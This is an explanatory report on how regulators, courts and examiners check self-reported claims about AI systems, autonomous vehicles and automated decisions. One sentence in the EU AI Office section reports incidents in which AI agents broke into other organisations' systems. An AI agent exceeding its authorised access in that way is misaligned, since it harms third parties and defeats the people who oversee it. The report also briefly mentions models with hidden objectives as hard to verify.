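Neither state routinely checks whether the disclosures are true. Schwab points out in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that a New York developer must describe how it uses outside assessors but need not let any of them verify its claims. It can comply by hiring either rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants". Schwab also sees a perverse incentive to promise little, because a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation.

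Publication partly addresses the second point, since anyone can compare a weak framework with a competitor's, but not the first, because readers cannot see whether engineers follow the framework. Schwab wants accredited assessors to check whether they do, repeat the developer's capability tests, attack its safeguards and judge whether the framework is adequate. Her main precedent is the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes. New York's office starts from a weaker position than that regulator did, since Schwab says it currently lacks the necessary expertise.

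*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes a similar argument about the summaries of training data that some laws require. Existing privacy and consumer agencies probably can't check whether these summaries are misleading, so the paper recommends against requiring disclosures that are impossible to verify unless lawmakers also set up ways to support verification. That may be too strict, because a statement nobody can verify now may still be useful if a lawsuit or a leak exposes the facts later.

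Even an agency with no technical staff can check a company's statements about its system for contradictions. In a note on the new state laws, Cooley (2026) observes that developers' safety disclosures now exist alongside their securities filings, investor presentations and marketing. If a company tells a safety regulator that its system often fails but tells investors that the system is reliable, the company may be liable under the AI law, securities or consumer law, or both.

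### Answers to the EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It gained enforcement powers over them on 2 August 2026. It prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, and can use formal powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns.

The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. According to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered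 were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

A false answer is an offence even if the company's model complies with every other rule. A partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, makes this point about both refusals and misleading answers. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII* gives a lower limit for misleading national authorities, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

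The Omnibus also made the AI Office the supervisor of many AI systems whose provider built the underlying model itself. The lower limit applies here. A company need not answer a "simple request", but any answer it gives must be correct and not misleading. If the Office asks by formal decision, the company must answer. Only the warning attached to a decision mentions fines for "incomplete" information, but a later article allows fines for incomplete answers to "a request" of either kind, so it is unclear how much a company may leave out of a voluntary reply. If the AI Office suspects an omission, it should probably ask by decision.

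The Office can order the company to keep the data and documents needed to check its compliance. It can reopen a case it closed in return for promises if it later learns that it relied on misleading information. It has technical staff and can inspect a company, so it is better placed than New York, but it still has to choose which answers to check.

### How many public claims outsiders can check

Two papers at workshops of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning measured how much support AI developers offer for their public claims. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined whether an outsider could check each of 61 claims, taken from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with it. Chaudhury scored each claim's reproducibility on a six-field rubric. Only 21%, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The rest failed mostly because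 the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described its test procedure, or outsiders lacked access to what they needed to repeat the test.

In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards (information sheets that developers publish with their models) on the sharing site Hugging Face, and from 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Support was weakest for safety claims, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

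Neither rubric measures whether the claims are true. A claim counts as verifiable if the developer describes its test fully enough for anyone to rerun it, even if the rerun would show that the claim is false. A claim may also be accurate when the developer has published nothing to support it. The studies cover only public information, so a regulator who can demand the missing test procedures could check more than 21% of Chaudhury's claims.

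The two percentages are not comparable either. The researchers used different scales and kinds of document, and HELM's reports are not developers' statements about their own models. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept, and with 61 claims, sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere between roughly 13% and 33%. Mahule's range for the well-supported share, 33.5% to 42.8%, accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that another rater would have scored the claims differently.

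*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* has the same limitation. It scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept promises made in 2023, and the average was 52%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting their models' weights from theft. Those companies may still guard their weights, since a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its security, but the public has only the companies' own statements to rely on.

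The findings still help an examiner, because two of Chaudhury's three main causes of failure are easy to fix. The examiner can ask the party to clarify an ambiguous statement and to provide the full test procedure. The third cause, lack of access to the model, is harder to fix.

### Cruise and the missing part of the story

A statement can be easy to check and still mislead. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

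Cruise met regulators the next day, when many of its staff already knew about the dragging. A law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate found that the company's representatives had not mentioned it. They had tried to play the full video, relying on it to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection interfered. Cruise's first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, described the collision but not the dragging.

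California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part of the video up to the first stop, but Cruise disputed this. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

The fines came later, totaled only about $2.1 million, and plainly hurt Cruise less than losing its permits did. Cruise paid $112,500 in a settlement with California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to the federal regulator. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors deferred the case in return. A month later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.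 The crash and the cost of competing also contributed to that decision, so nobody can say how much of the loss came from the omission.

Cruise had a video that contradicted the impression the company gave. Two agencies discovered the omission within weeks by comparing what they knew. An examiner should therefore ask for a copy of any recording, rather than just a viewing, and should ask other agencies what the company told them. For many claims about AI processes, there is no comparable record to check.

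### When a false statement pays

Suppose a false statement would gain a company €20 million and the fine for it is €60 million. If *p* is the chance that the company has to pay the fine, its expected profit from lying is 20 − 60*p* million euros, which is negative only when *p* is greater than one third. If the company also has to give up the €20 million when caught, the threshold falls to one quarter, because it then keeps the gain only if it isn't caught.

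Deterrence depends on the chance of paying the fine, which is lower than the chance of an investigation. If there is a 50% chance of an investigation, an 80% chance that it uncovers the lie and an 80% chance that this leads to the full fine, the overall chance is 32%, which is too low to deter a company that keeps its gain.

Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for a general-purpose model provider with a turnover of €2 billion is €60 million. If the same company misled a national authority about a product, the limit would be 1% of turnover, or €20 million, and lying would at least break even on average, even if detection were certain. California's fine of $1 million per violation is smaller still. Where the possible gain is that large, a fine will deter lying only if the company also risks losing customers, a permit or a lawsuit. This calculation leaves out honesty and the fear of personal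 disgrace, which keep many people truthful even when lying would be profitable.

Self-attestation works well where someone else is likely to have evidence of the truth. If a developer says it bought a licensed dataset, the seller has an invoice. If it says web search was off in March, thousands of customers may have saved answers containing links. An examiner can reasonably accept such statements and check a random few, which takes far less work than investigating everyone. Self-attestation works less well for a claim that a model has no hidden objective, because there may be no outside record to contradict it and the developer itself may not know.

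Employees can make it more likely that outsiders discover facts a company keeps internal. SB 53 protects certain staff who report serious risks, and it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU's whistleblower protections now cover breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has its own reporting tool. A tip can point an investigator to a particular document or meeting, which is often the hardest thing for an outsider to find. The informant may be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the examiner should treat the tip as a lead and look for records that support it.

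Whistleblowers can't help when only one person knows the facts. Jason Allen made his picture alone, so no colleague could have confirmed or contradicted his count of prompts.

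## Checking records of how a person used the AI

Even when someone works alone with an image generator, the software receives every request and returns every picture. If the user or the service kept these requests and pictures, an examiner can compare them with the user's later account. How much this helps depends on what the user must prove. In American copyright law, the user must prove control over the details of the picture. Most of the decisions so far come from the Copyright Office.

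### The finding about prompts and what could reopen it

Copyright protects the particular way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. In its January 2025 report, the Copyright Office treated prompts as instructions that convey ideas. *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works*, a commentary by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes one of the report's examples, a prompt for a cat in glasses smoking a pipe in a highly detailed wood setting. The output included the cat, glasses and pipe but not the setting, and the system supplied the cat's breed.

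The Office also relied on the randomness of the outputs and on the fact that some systems rewrite prompts. It described revising a prompt many times as only "re-rolling" the dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them (quoted by the Canadian lawyer Sookman in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, 2025). According to IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), the Office also wrote that even expert researchers have limited ability to predict how a particular model will behave.

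These are claims about technology, so new evidence could overturn them. The Office accepts that a future system might give users so much control that the machine's part becomes "rote or mechanical". An applicant who wanted to reopen the finding could test how often the model they used produces the requested features, how much pictures from the same prompt differ, and whether the rest of a picture stays the same when the user changes one instruction. Newer editing models may do well on the last test, because a user can ask for a red coat to become blue and keep everything else. Allen could only accept a whole image or reject it and try again, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's brief.

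Making models follow prompts more closely might still not be enough, because part of the Office's reasoning is legal. A customer who describes a painting to an artist does not become its author when the artist follows the description closely. The brief cites a case in which a woman who told programmers what a piece of software should do was not its author. In another, a man who gave a printer a set of maps with detailed directions could be the author, because the printer only had to transcribe them. Most prompts are unlike the maps because they leave so much out. A hundred-word prompt takes up about 600 bytes, while a modest compressed picture might take 200,000. The comparison is crude, since many of those bytes describe texture that nobody cares about, but even a model that follows the prompt perfectly has to supply most of the picture.

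Sookman replies that copyright does not have to cover every part of a work. If a prompt sets out an original plot in detail, the plot might be protectable in the resulting story even though the AI generated the sentences. This is a good objection for long, original prompts but a weak one for a prompt like "cute bunny". Perkins Coie finds a different inconsistency in how the Office treats a tool that removes an unwanted object from a photograph. The Office regards the tool as mere assistance, although it has to make up whatever was behind the object. The firm also notes that the Office's views do not bind the courts.

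### What applicants must disclose

An applicant must tell the Office if more than a trivial part of a work is AI-generated, and must exclude that part from the claim. A brief statement is enough. The Office does not ask what proportion of the work each tool made. By January 2026, it had registered thousands of works made with AI.

This self-attestation has unusual legal force. A registration certificate creates a presumption that the facts stated in it are correct, so a rival who doubts them may have to disprove them in court. An applicant who knowingly leaves something out risks having the registration invalidated. The brief cites a 2023 decision in which a court invalidated a registration because the claimant had not excluded another person's material.

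In the two best-known AI cases, the Office learned from the press that the applicant had used AI. Kris Kashtanova registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, without saying that Midjourney had made the pictures. According to *A New Dawn for Copyright*, a commentary by the law firm Manatt, the Office read about this online and threatened in October 2022 to cancel the registration unless it received more information. Allen's application did not mention AI either, but his picture had won a prize at the Colorado State Fair and become national news. An unknown applicant who left out the same information would probably have received a certificate.

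### Three applications and their records

The Fashion Law reports that Kashtanova told the Copyright Office about a process of trial and error involving "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". In February 2023 the Office limited the registration to the comic's text and the selection and arrangement of its words and pictures. It excluded the pictures themselves, reasoning that users cannot predict what Midjourney will make.

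The Office's correspondence about the comic contains a prompt for a hologram of an elderly woman named Raya, with curly hair, inside a Star Trek spaceship. The resulting picture has a generic science-fiction setting and no elderly woman. The Office has since used this example against Allen, to show that even a specific prompt does not determine the result. Applicants who disclose their prompts can therefore expect an examiner to look for mismatches between prompt and picture, which gives them a reason to disclose as little as possible.

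Allen did just that. He said that revealing his prompts could be like explaining a magic trick, which seems less impressive once people know how it works. He described only the kinds of things they covered, such as tone, colours and composition. By his account, he used at least 624 prompts, and each produced four pictures, for a total of at least 2,496. He chose one, asked Midjourney for variations on it, chose again, enlarged the result and retouched it in Photoshop.

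The Office accepted the number but counted it against Allen, because it took hundreds of attempts as a sign that he had kept asking until the system happened to produce something he liked. Under American law, labour alone does not earn copyright, so even a perfect record of all 624 prompts would have proved his effort but not that he was the author.

Two other records could have helped him more. His final prompt would have shown which details he specified, and a before-and-after history of the Photoshop work would have shown what he added by hand. The first examiner thought he had added some creative authorship. But the review board said it would need more information to judge the Photoshop edits, according to Ladhani's (2026) comparison of six of the Office's decisions, *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*.

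Allen probably can no longer supply them in the lawsuit, because a court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only what the agency had in front of it. Allen asked for judgment in August 2025, and the Office responded with its own motion in January 2026. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026, and Romano Law reported that the motions were still pending in early July. The judge could uphold the refusal because Allen would not exclude the machine-made part, without deciding whether prompts can ever give control. The Office argues that if Allen wins, the court can only order it to reconsider.

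The third applicant, Kent Keirsey, had better records. His picture *A Single Piece of American Cheese* began as an image from the generator Stable Diffusion, and Ladhani says he then erased, adjusted and edited parts of it. The Office first refused to register the picture, but reversed its decision in January 2025 after Keirsey submitted a detailed history of his changes and argued that he had creatively selected and arranged the parts. Ladhani calls it the first registration of an image made entirely from AI-generated material. Keirsey runs Invoke, the company whose software kept the history, so he had a commercial interest in showing that such records can support a registration.

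Keirsey's records may not be why he succeeded where Allen failed, because he also claimed less. He sought protection for his selection and arrangement, while Allen sought it for the whole image. Ladhani adds that Keirsey would probably have failed if he had only told the model to make the changes. An edit history is therefore most useful if it separates what the user did by hand from what the model redrew at the user's request.

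### Allen's comparison with photography

Allen argues that photographers do not have to meet the standard the Office applied to him. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the US Supreme Court accepted that a photograph could have an author even though a camera made the image. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, Allen argues that using AI is no different. He also points out that photographers benefit from luck, and cites a 1951 judgment which suggested that if a clap of thunder makes an engraver's hand slip, the engraver may adopt the result and copyright it.

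The Office answers that the photographer in *Sarony* posed the sitter, chose the costume and arranged the light, and that his copyright rested on those decisions. A photographer's copyright does not cover everything in the frame either. In a 2013 case about a picture of a father carrying his daughter, the court held that the copyright did not cover their pose, clothes or the church behind them. The engraver's slip came from his own hand, so he was not adopting anyone else's expression.

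The Office also does not say that randomness rules out copyright. In Perkins Coie's account of the 2025 report, Jackson Pollock did not control where every drop of paint fell, and a wildlife photographer does not control the animal, but each was principally responsible for how the work turned out. The question is how far the person constrained the process. This is a change from the letter about *Zarya of the Dawn*, which relied heavily on the user's inability to predict the output, and it means an applicant no longer has to show that they foresaw the picture.

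The Office has the stronger legal argument, since it offered Allen the same protection for his own contribution that a photographer gets. Allen's complaint is stronger as a point about proof, because the Office does not normally ask photographers how they took a picture, even though someone who leaves a motion-triggered camera in a forest may control very little of what it records.

### What Chinese courts asked for

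Chinese courts have been more willing to treat prompts as authorship, and they have paid closer attention to the claimant's records.

In *Li v Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court heard a claim over a portrait of a young woman that Li had generated with Stable Diffusion and Liu had used online without permission. Li gave the court his prompts, settings and random seed, and showed how the picture changed when he altered them. The court held that these choices reflected his own judgement and made him the author, and it awarded him 500 yuan (about $70).

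A court in Zhangjiagang, in eastern China, reached the opposite result in a case reported in 2025. A designer had used Midjourney to make pictures of children's chairs shaped like butterflies, and she sued a company that sold similar chairs. She could not produce original records of how she had made the pictures or generate the pictures again. The court found too little evidence of her own creative choices.

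The Beijing Internet Court later rejected a claim to an AI-generated picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant. The claimant had no original records and instead offered a simulation in which he repeated the process after the dispute had begun. The court held that this did not prove how he had made the original picture.

Li's demonstration also took place after the event, so timing alone cannot explain the different results. The link to the disputed picture explains the difference better. A seed is commonly one of about four billion numbers, so a person without the original seed and prompt has almost no chance of finding a combination that gives the same picture. A claimant who can regenerate it exactly almost certainly has the original settings. A simulation that produces a similar pendant shows only that the software can make such pendants, which anyone could have demonstrated.

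An exact match does not prove who chose the settings, though. Popular programs for running Stable Diffusion write the prompt, seed and settings into the image file, so a person who downloads the original file may be able to read them and repeat the process. Many websites remove this information from uploaded pictures. An examiner should find out whether the claimant's version was ever public with the settings still in it.

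The same records can also matter more in some countries than in others. Ladhani notes that under Japan's guidance, the content of the prompts and the number of attempts are both factors. Allen's count would at least be relevant there.

### What a usable log contains

The examiner should ask for the original log files rather than screenshots or a summary, and should look for the following:

- every prompt, both as the user typed it and as the system passed it to the model
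- the settings, the seed and the exact model version
- any picture the user uploaded
- every output, including the rejected ones, with a note of which earlier picture it was based on
- later edits, ideally as a layered file that keeps each change separate
- the time of each step

A list of prompts alone doesn't show whether the user fed each chosen picture back into the system, and this link between pictures is easy to overlook. If the user did, the early choices shaped the later results. The Office says that nothing in the record shows that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney handled the last one.

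The next step is to establish who has held the log. A file on the applicant's computer is weak evidence by itself, because the applicant can edit it and reset the computer's clock. A copy from the service is better, although operators' logs also have problems. A hash of the log, lodged with a lawyer before the dispute, would show whether the log was changed later.

The examiner can then compare the log with records the applicant does not control, such as emails, cloud backups or the service's bills. Some editing programs also attach content credentials, signed data about a file's origin, which may confirm a date. The examiner can also catch a careless forgery by checking whether the times in the log are possible. If the service took a minute per request and handled one at a time, 624 requests would have taken more than ten hours, so the examiner should ask the applicant to explain a log that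 shows them all in one afternoon.

The examiner can replay the log by running the recorded prompts again with the same model, settings and seeds. A random sample is usually enough. If a fifth of the entries are false and a replay always exposes a false entry, a sample of ten would miss all the false entries about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), and a sample of twenty about 1%. The examiner should choose the sample, since an applicant would choose entries that replay correctly.

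### Why an honest log may not replay

Exact replay works best when the user ran the model on their own computer and kept the weights. Many people use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines, and replay may then fail to reproduce even an accurate log.

The provider may have replaced the model or changed the software that rewrites prompts or filters pictures, and it may not let the user see or set the seed. Even with the same weights and seed, the arithmetic can come out slightly differently, because computers round numbers as they add them and the order of the additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant figures and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, the total rounds back to 1.00 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. Graphics processors do millions of such additions, and the order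 can depend on the hardware or on how many other users' requests the machine is handling. The differences are usually tiny, but they can grow because an image model works in many stages, each starting from the result of the last.

If rerunning a logged request fails to reproduce the picture, that is weak evidence of dishonesty, unless the model ran under conditions that should have reproduced it. The examiner should first run the same request several times on the service today. If those runs differ, the examiner cannot expect an exact match with a picture from two years ago. A near match, with the same composition and small differences in texture, is still some evidence that the log is accurate.

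### How a log can mislead

An applicant can fabricate a log by having a language model write 600 plausible prompts in minutes and using a short program to add dates. Matching outputs are harder to fabricate, but an applicant can work backwards from the finished picture. An image model that turns sketches into paintings can often also turn a painting into a convincing pencil sketch, which the applicant can present as the original drawing. An old email with the sketch attached is much better evidence than the sketch alone.

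Selective deletion is harder to detect because every entry left in the log is genuine. Suppose a user requests forty pictures of a figure in a hat, and the model includes the hat in only ten. If the user deletes the other thirty, the model appears from the log to have followed the request every time, when the true rate was 25%. The examiner should compare the number of entries with the number of requests on the service's bill, and look for gaps in the job numbers if the service uses them.

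Some software guards against deletion by including the hash of the previous entry in each new entry. If someone removes an entry, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. But a user who controls the whole file can recompute every hash after the deletion, so the protection works only if somebody else has received a recent hash.

Even a complete log may be attributed to the wrong person, because it identifies an account, and the account holder's assistant or client may have typed the prompts.

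### Sorting one picture into its parts

Ladhani proposes that the Office ask what the person contributed, how much they controlled it, and whether their contribution is perceptible in the final work. If it isn't perceptible, the applicant would have to prove it with other evidence. Ladhani concedes that keeping a detailed history burdens artists, but software can record most of it automatically.

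Suppose an illustrator draws a fox standing on a jetty, with a lighthouse in the distance. She uploads the sketch to a model on her own computer with the prompt "a fox in a red raincoat on a jetty, stormy evening, watercolour". She generates forty pictures, picks one and paints a lantern into the fox's paw. The log and layered file she kept help verify this account, as does the email in which she sent the sketch to a friend a month earlier.

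The examiner first regenerates the chosen picture and gets an exact match. She then makes twenty more from the same sketch and prompt, changing only the seed, so any differences between them come from chance. She also removes the sketch, and then individual phrases from the prompt, to see what changes. The last column of the table below applies the Copyright Office's approach.

| Feature | What the examiner finds | Source | Can the illustrator claim it? |
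|---|---|---|---|
| The fox's pose and the lighthouse's position | They match the sketch, and vary once the sketch is removed | Uploaded sketch | Yes |
| The red raincoat | It appears in all 20 pictures and disappears without the phrase, but its cut and folds vary | Prompt for the coat, chance for its form | No |
| The fox's orange fur | It appears in all 20 pictures, though the prompt does not mention colour | The model's habits | No |
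| Three gulls | Gulls appear in 6 of the 20 pictures, and the prompt does not mention them | Chance | No |
| The lantern | It is missing from the generated file, and the layered file contains the brushstrokes | Hand painting | Yes, if it is creative enough |

Consistently orange fur does not prove that the illustrator controlled the color, because the model makes foxes orange whether or not anyone asks. The illustrator may have picked this picture out of forty for its gulls, but the Copyright Office does not treat choosing one output as authorship of what is in it. Allen's lawyers concede that picking a shell on the beach may not make someone its owner. If the illustrator arranged several of the pictures into a book, she could claim copyright in the arrangement, as Kashtanova did.

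She should therefore register the picture with a note excluding the AI-generated material. A court that followed *Li v Liu* might also give her credit for the prompt and settings recorded in the same log.

Even under a single law, two examiners could accept every entry in the log and still disagree about the first row of the table. The Office registered Kashtanova's *Rose Enigma*, which began as a drawing, because the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the roses were still clearly visible in the output. The registration excluded the realistic lighting and shadows the model had added. But the Office refused *Suryast*, which Ankit Sahni made by giving an AI tool his own photograph, van Gogh's *The Starry Night* as a style to imitate, and a number that set how strongly to apply the style. The Office found that Sahni's contribution could no longer be separated from the machine's. Perkins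 Coie's lawyers thought parts of the photograph were still visible in the image. A fuller log would not have settled this, because the disagreement was about how much of the photograph had survived in the result.

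## Checking logs of whether a person or the system decided

An artist working with an image generator can keep her own record of what she did. A pedestrian hit by a partly automated car, or a job applicant rejected with the help of software, has no such record. The carmaker or the employer holds the log, and will often prefer to say that a person was in charge. For the carmaker, this shifts the blame to the driver, and for the employer, it means that many rules on automated decisions do not apply.

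### The recorder in automated cars

UN Regulation 157, which applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate on a motorway while the driver does something else. The system must signal the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. Since the driver and the manufacturer could each blame the other after a crash, the regulation requires a recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD).

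The recorder logs the date and time whenever the system switches on or off, issues a takeover request to the driver, begins an emergency manoeuvre, or starts to stop the car because nobody has responded. Suppose a car crashes at 14:02:15. If the log shows a takeover request at 14:02:09 and no response, the system was still driving. If it shows that the driver braked at 14:02:11 and the system switched off, the driver was in control, but had only four seconds to act before the crash.

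The list can therefore show who was driving, which the research company TRL calls "operational responsibility", but not who was at fault. It contains no camera images, so it does not show what an attentive driver could have seen. According to meeting records on the website GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that people could use the data to decide liability, but that this was not the main purpose.

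An examiner also has to know how the regulation defines each event. For example, one entry records that the system abandoned a lane change. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* describes an amendment clarifying that this means abandoning the manoeuvre itself, not the longer procedure that begins with the indicator. Without that definition, two experts reading the same entry could disagree about whether the car had begun to move towards the next lane.

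### Benavides v. Tesla

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, requires the driver to keep watching the road, so it is not a system of this kind. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. His Model S went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h), killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

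Tesla blamed McGee alone, arguing that the law and the owner's manual required him to stay in control whether or not Autopilot was on. It also said his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. McGee admitted using Autopilot, so a record of when it was on could not have settled the case. The plaintiffs wanted to know what the car had detected and whether it had warned him.

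The car had recorded much of this. Electrek (2025), a news site that worked from the trial transcript, reports that within about three minutes of the crash the car packed its video and sensor data into one file, sent the file to Tesla and deleted its own copy. The deletion only marked the space as free to reuse, so the data was still on the chip. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes testimony from Tesla's Autopilot team suggesting that someone at the company had probably deleted Tesla's copy too.

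Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data for him and told him it was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the file, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it. The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the file for years without success.

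In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the computers from the police. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected because this could have started a software update and overwritten the file. He worked instead from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of everything in the unit's memory. Within minutes he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received the file just after the crash.

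A video made from the data showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and a pedestrian about 116 feet (35 metres) away, while planning a path through the place where the couple stood. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both claims can be true. At 62 mph a car covers 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds, so a warning at that point would have come very late, but a driver looking ahead might have seen the signs at the end of the road well before the car detected anyone.

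In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The company had to pay $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy". Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla's appeal was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) recorded a brief supporting Tesla.

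An examiner who receives a device should have an expert copy its memory before anyone switches it on. The expert should also look for traces of uploads, because a company that says it has no data from the device may have forgotten the uploads or may not want to disclose them.

### When a decision is "solely automated"

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. It can avoid the restriction by having an employee make the final decision, but guidance from European data protection authorities requires the employee to have the authority and competence to change the result and to give the decision more than a token review.

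In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the article to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her data, and SCHUFA said that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the rule would not cover the agency, which did not make the loan decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

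After this ruling, an examiner needs evidence of how the lender used the score, and the lender has it in its files, not SCHUFA. The most useful figure is the share of applicants with low scores who still got a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. If a third of low scorers had received loans after talking to a bank employee, it would be much harder to say that the score had decided the outcome.

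New York City's Local Law 144 similarly depends on how much an automated tool contributes to a hiring decision, but it largely leaves employers to judge that themselves. An employer who uses a tool to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The city's rules interpret this phrase narrowly, covering a tool only if its score is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor, or is used to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the law does not apply to employers as long as human managers play the predominant role.

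Nobody has to approve that conclusion, and the employer does not have to publish it. When an employer has posted no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether it uses no tool, uses one that the law does not cover, or is breaking the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study that found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices among 267 employers. Gerchick et al. (2025) tried to collect every public audit and found them for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

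The published audits may also make hiring tools look less biased than they are. Most showed no bias above the usual regulatory threshold, but unpublished research suggested that many tools exceed it. The researchers suspected that employers with bad results did not publish them, since evidence of discrimination could lead to a lawsuit. Even a good result does not show that a manager made the decision. *Null Compliance* (2024) notes that the audits measure only whether a tool's results differ by race and gender.

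In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he called the enforcement "ineffective". Among 32 companies, the department had found one case of non-compliance and the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit. This weakness is to be expected of self-assessment, because an inspector who starts from what employers publish will mostly look at those who have admitted that the law applies to them.

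### What the AI Act requires companies to log

The EU's AI Act will give examiners more records of high-risk systems once its delayed rules take effect. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws can require them to keep the logs for longer.

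For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a watchlist, the Act requires logs to include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. At least two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For most other systems, the Act does not list what a log must contain.

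Even this more detailed log would not show whether the two people compared the faces properly or clicked "confirm" without paying attention. The Act also does not require a company to record how long a reviewer looked at a case, which documents she opened, or whether she formed her own view before seeing the recommendation. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but training certificates do not show how those people handled a particular case.

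Six months is also short, because a rejected applicant may need longer than that to learn that software was involved and find a lawyer. In the Tesla case, more than five years passed before the plaintiffs recovered the data.

### Testing whether the human review is real

An employer or agency that says "a person reviews every recommendation" is making a claim that its own records can partly test. The examiner can take four measurements, starting with those that need only existing logs:

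1. The agreement rate, meaning how often reviewers accept the system's recommendation.
2. The time they spend on each case, compared with the time it takes to read the file.
3. The overrides. The examiner should read them, check whether they came from one unusually independent reviewer, and find out whether managers let them stand.
4. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch. A tester slips deliberately wrong recommendations into the normal queue and counts how many the reviewers correct.

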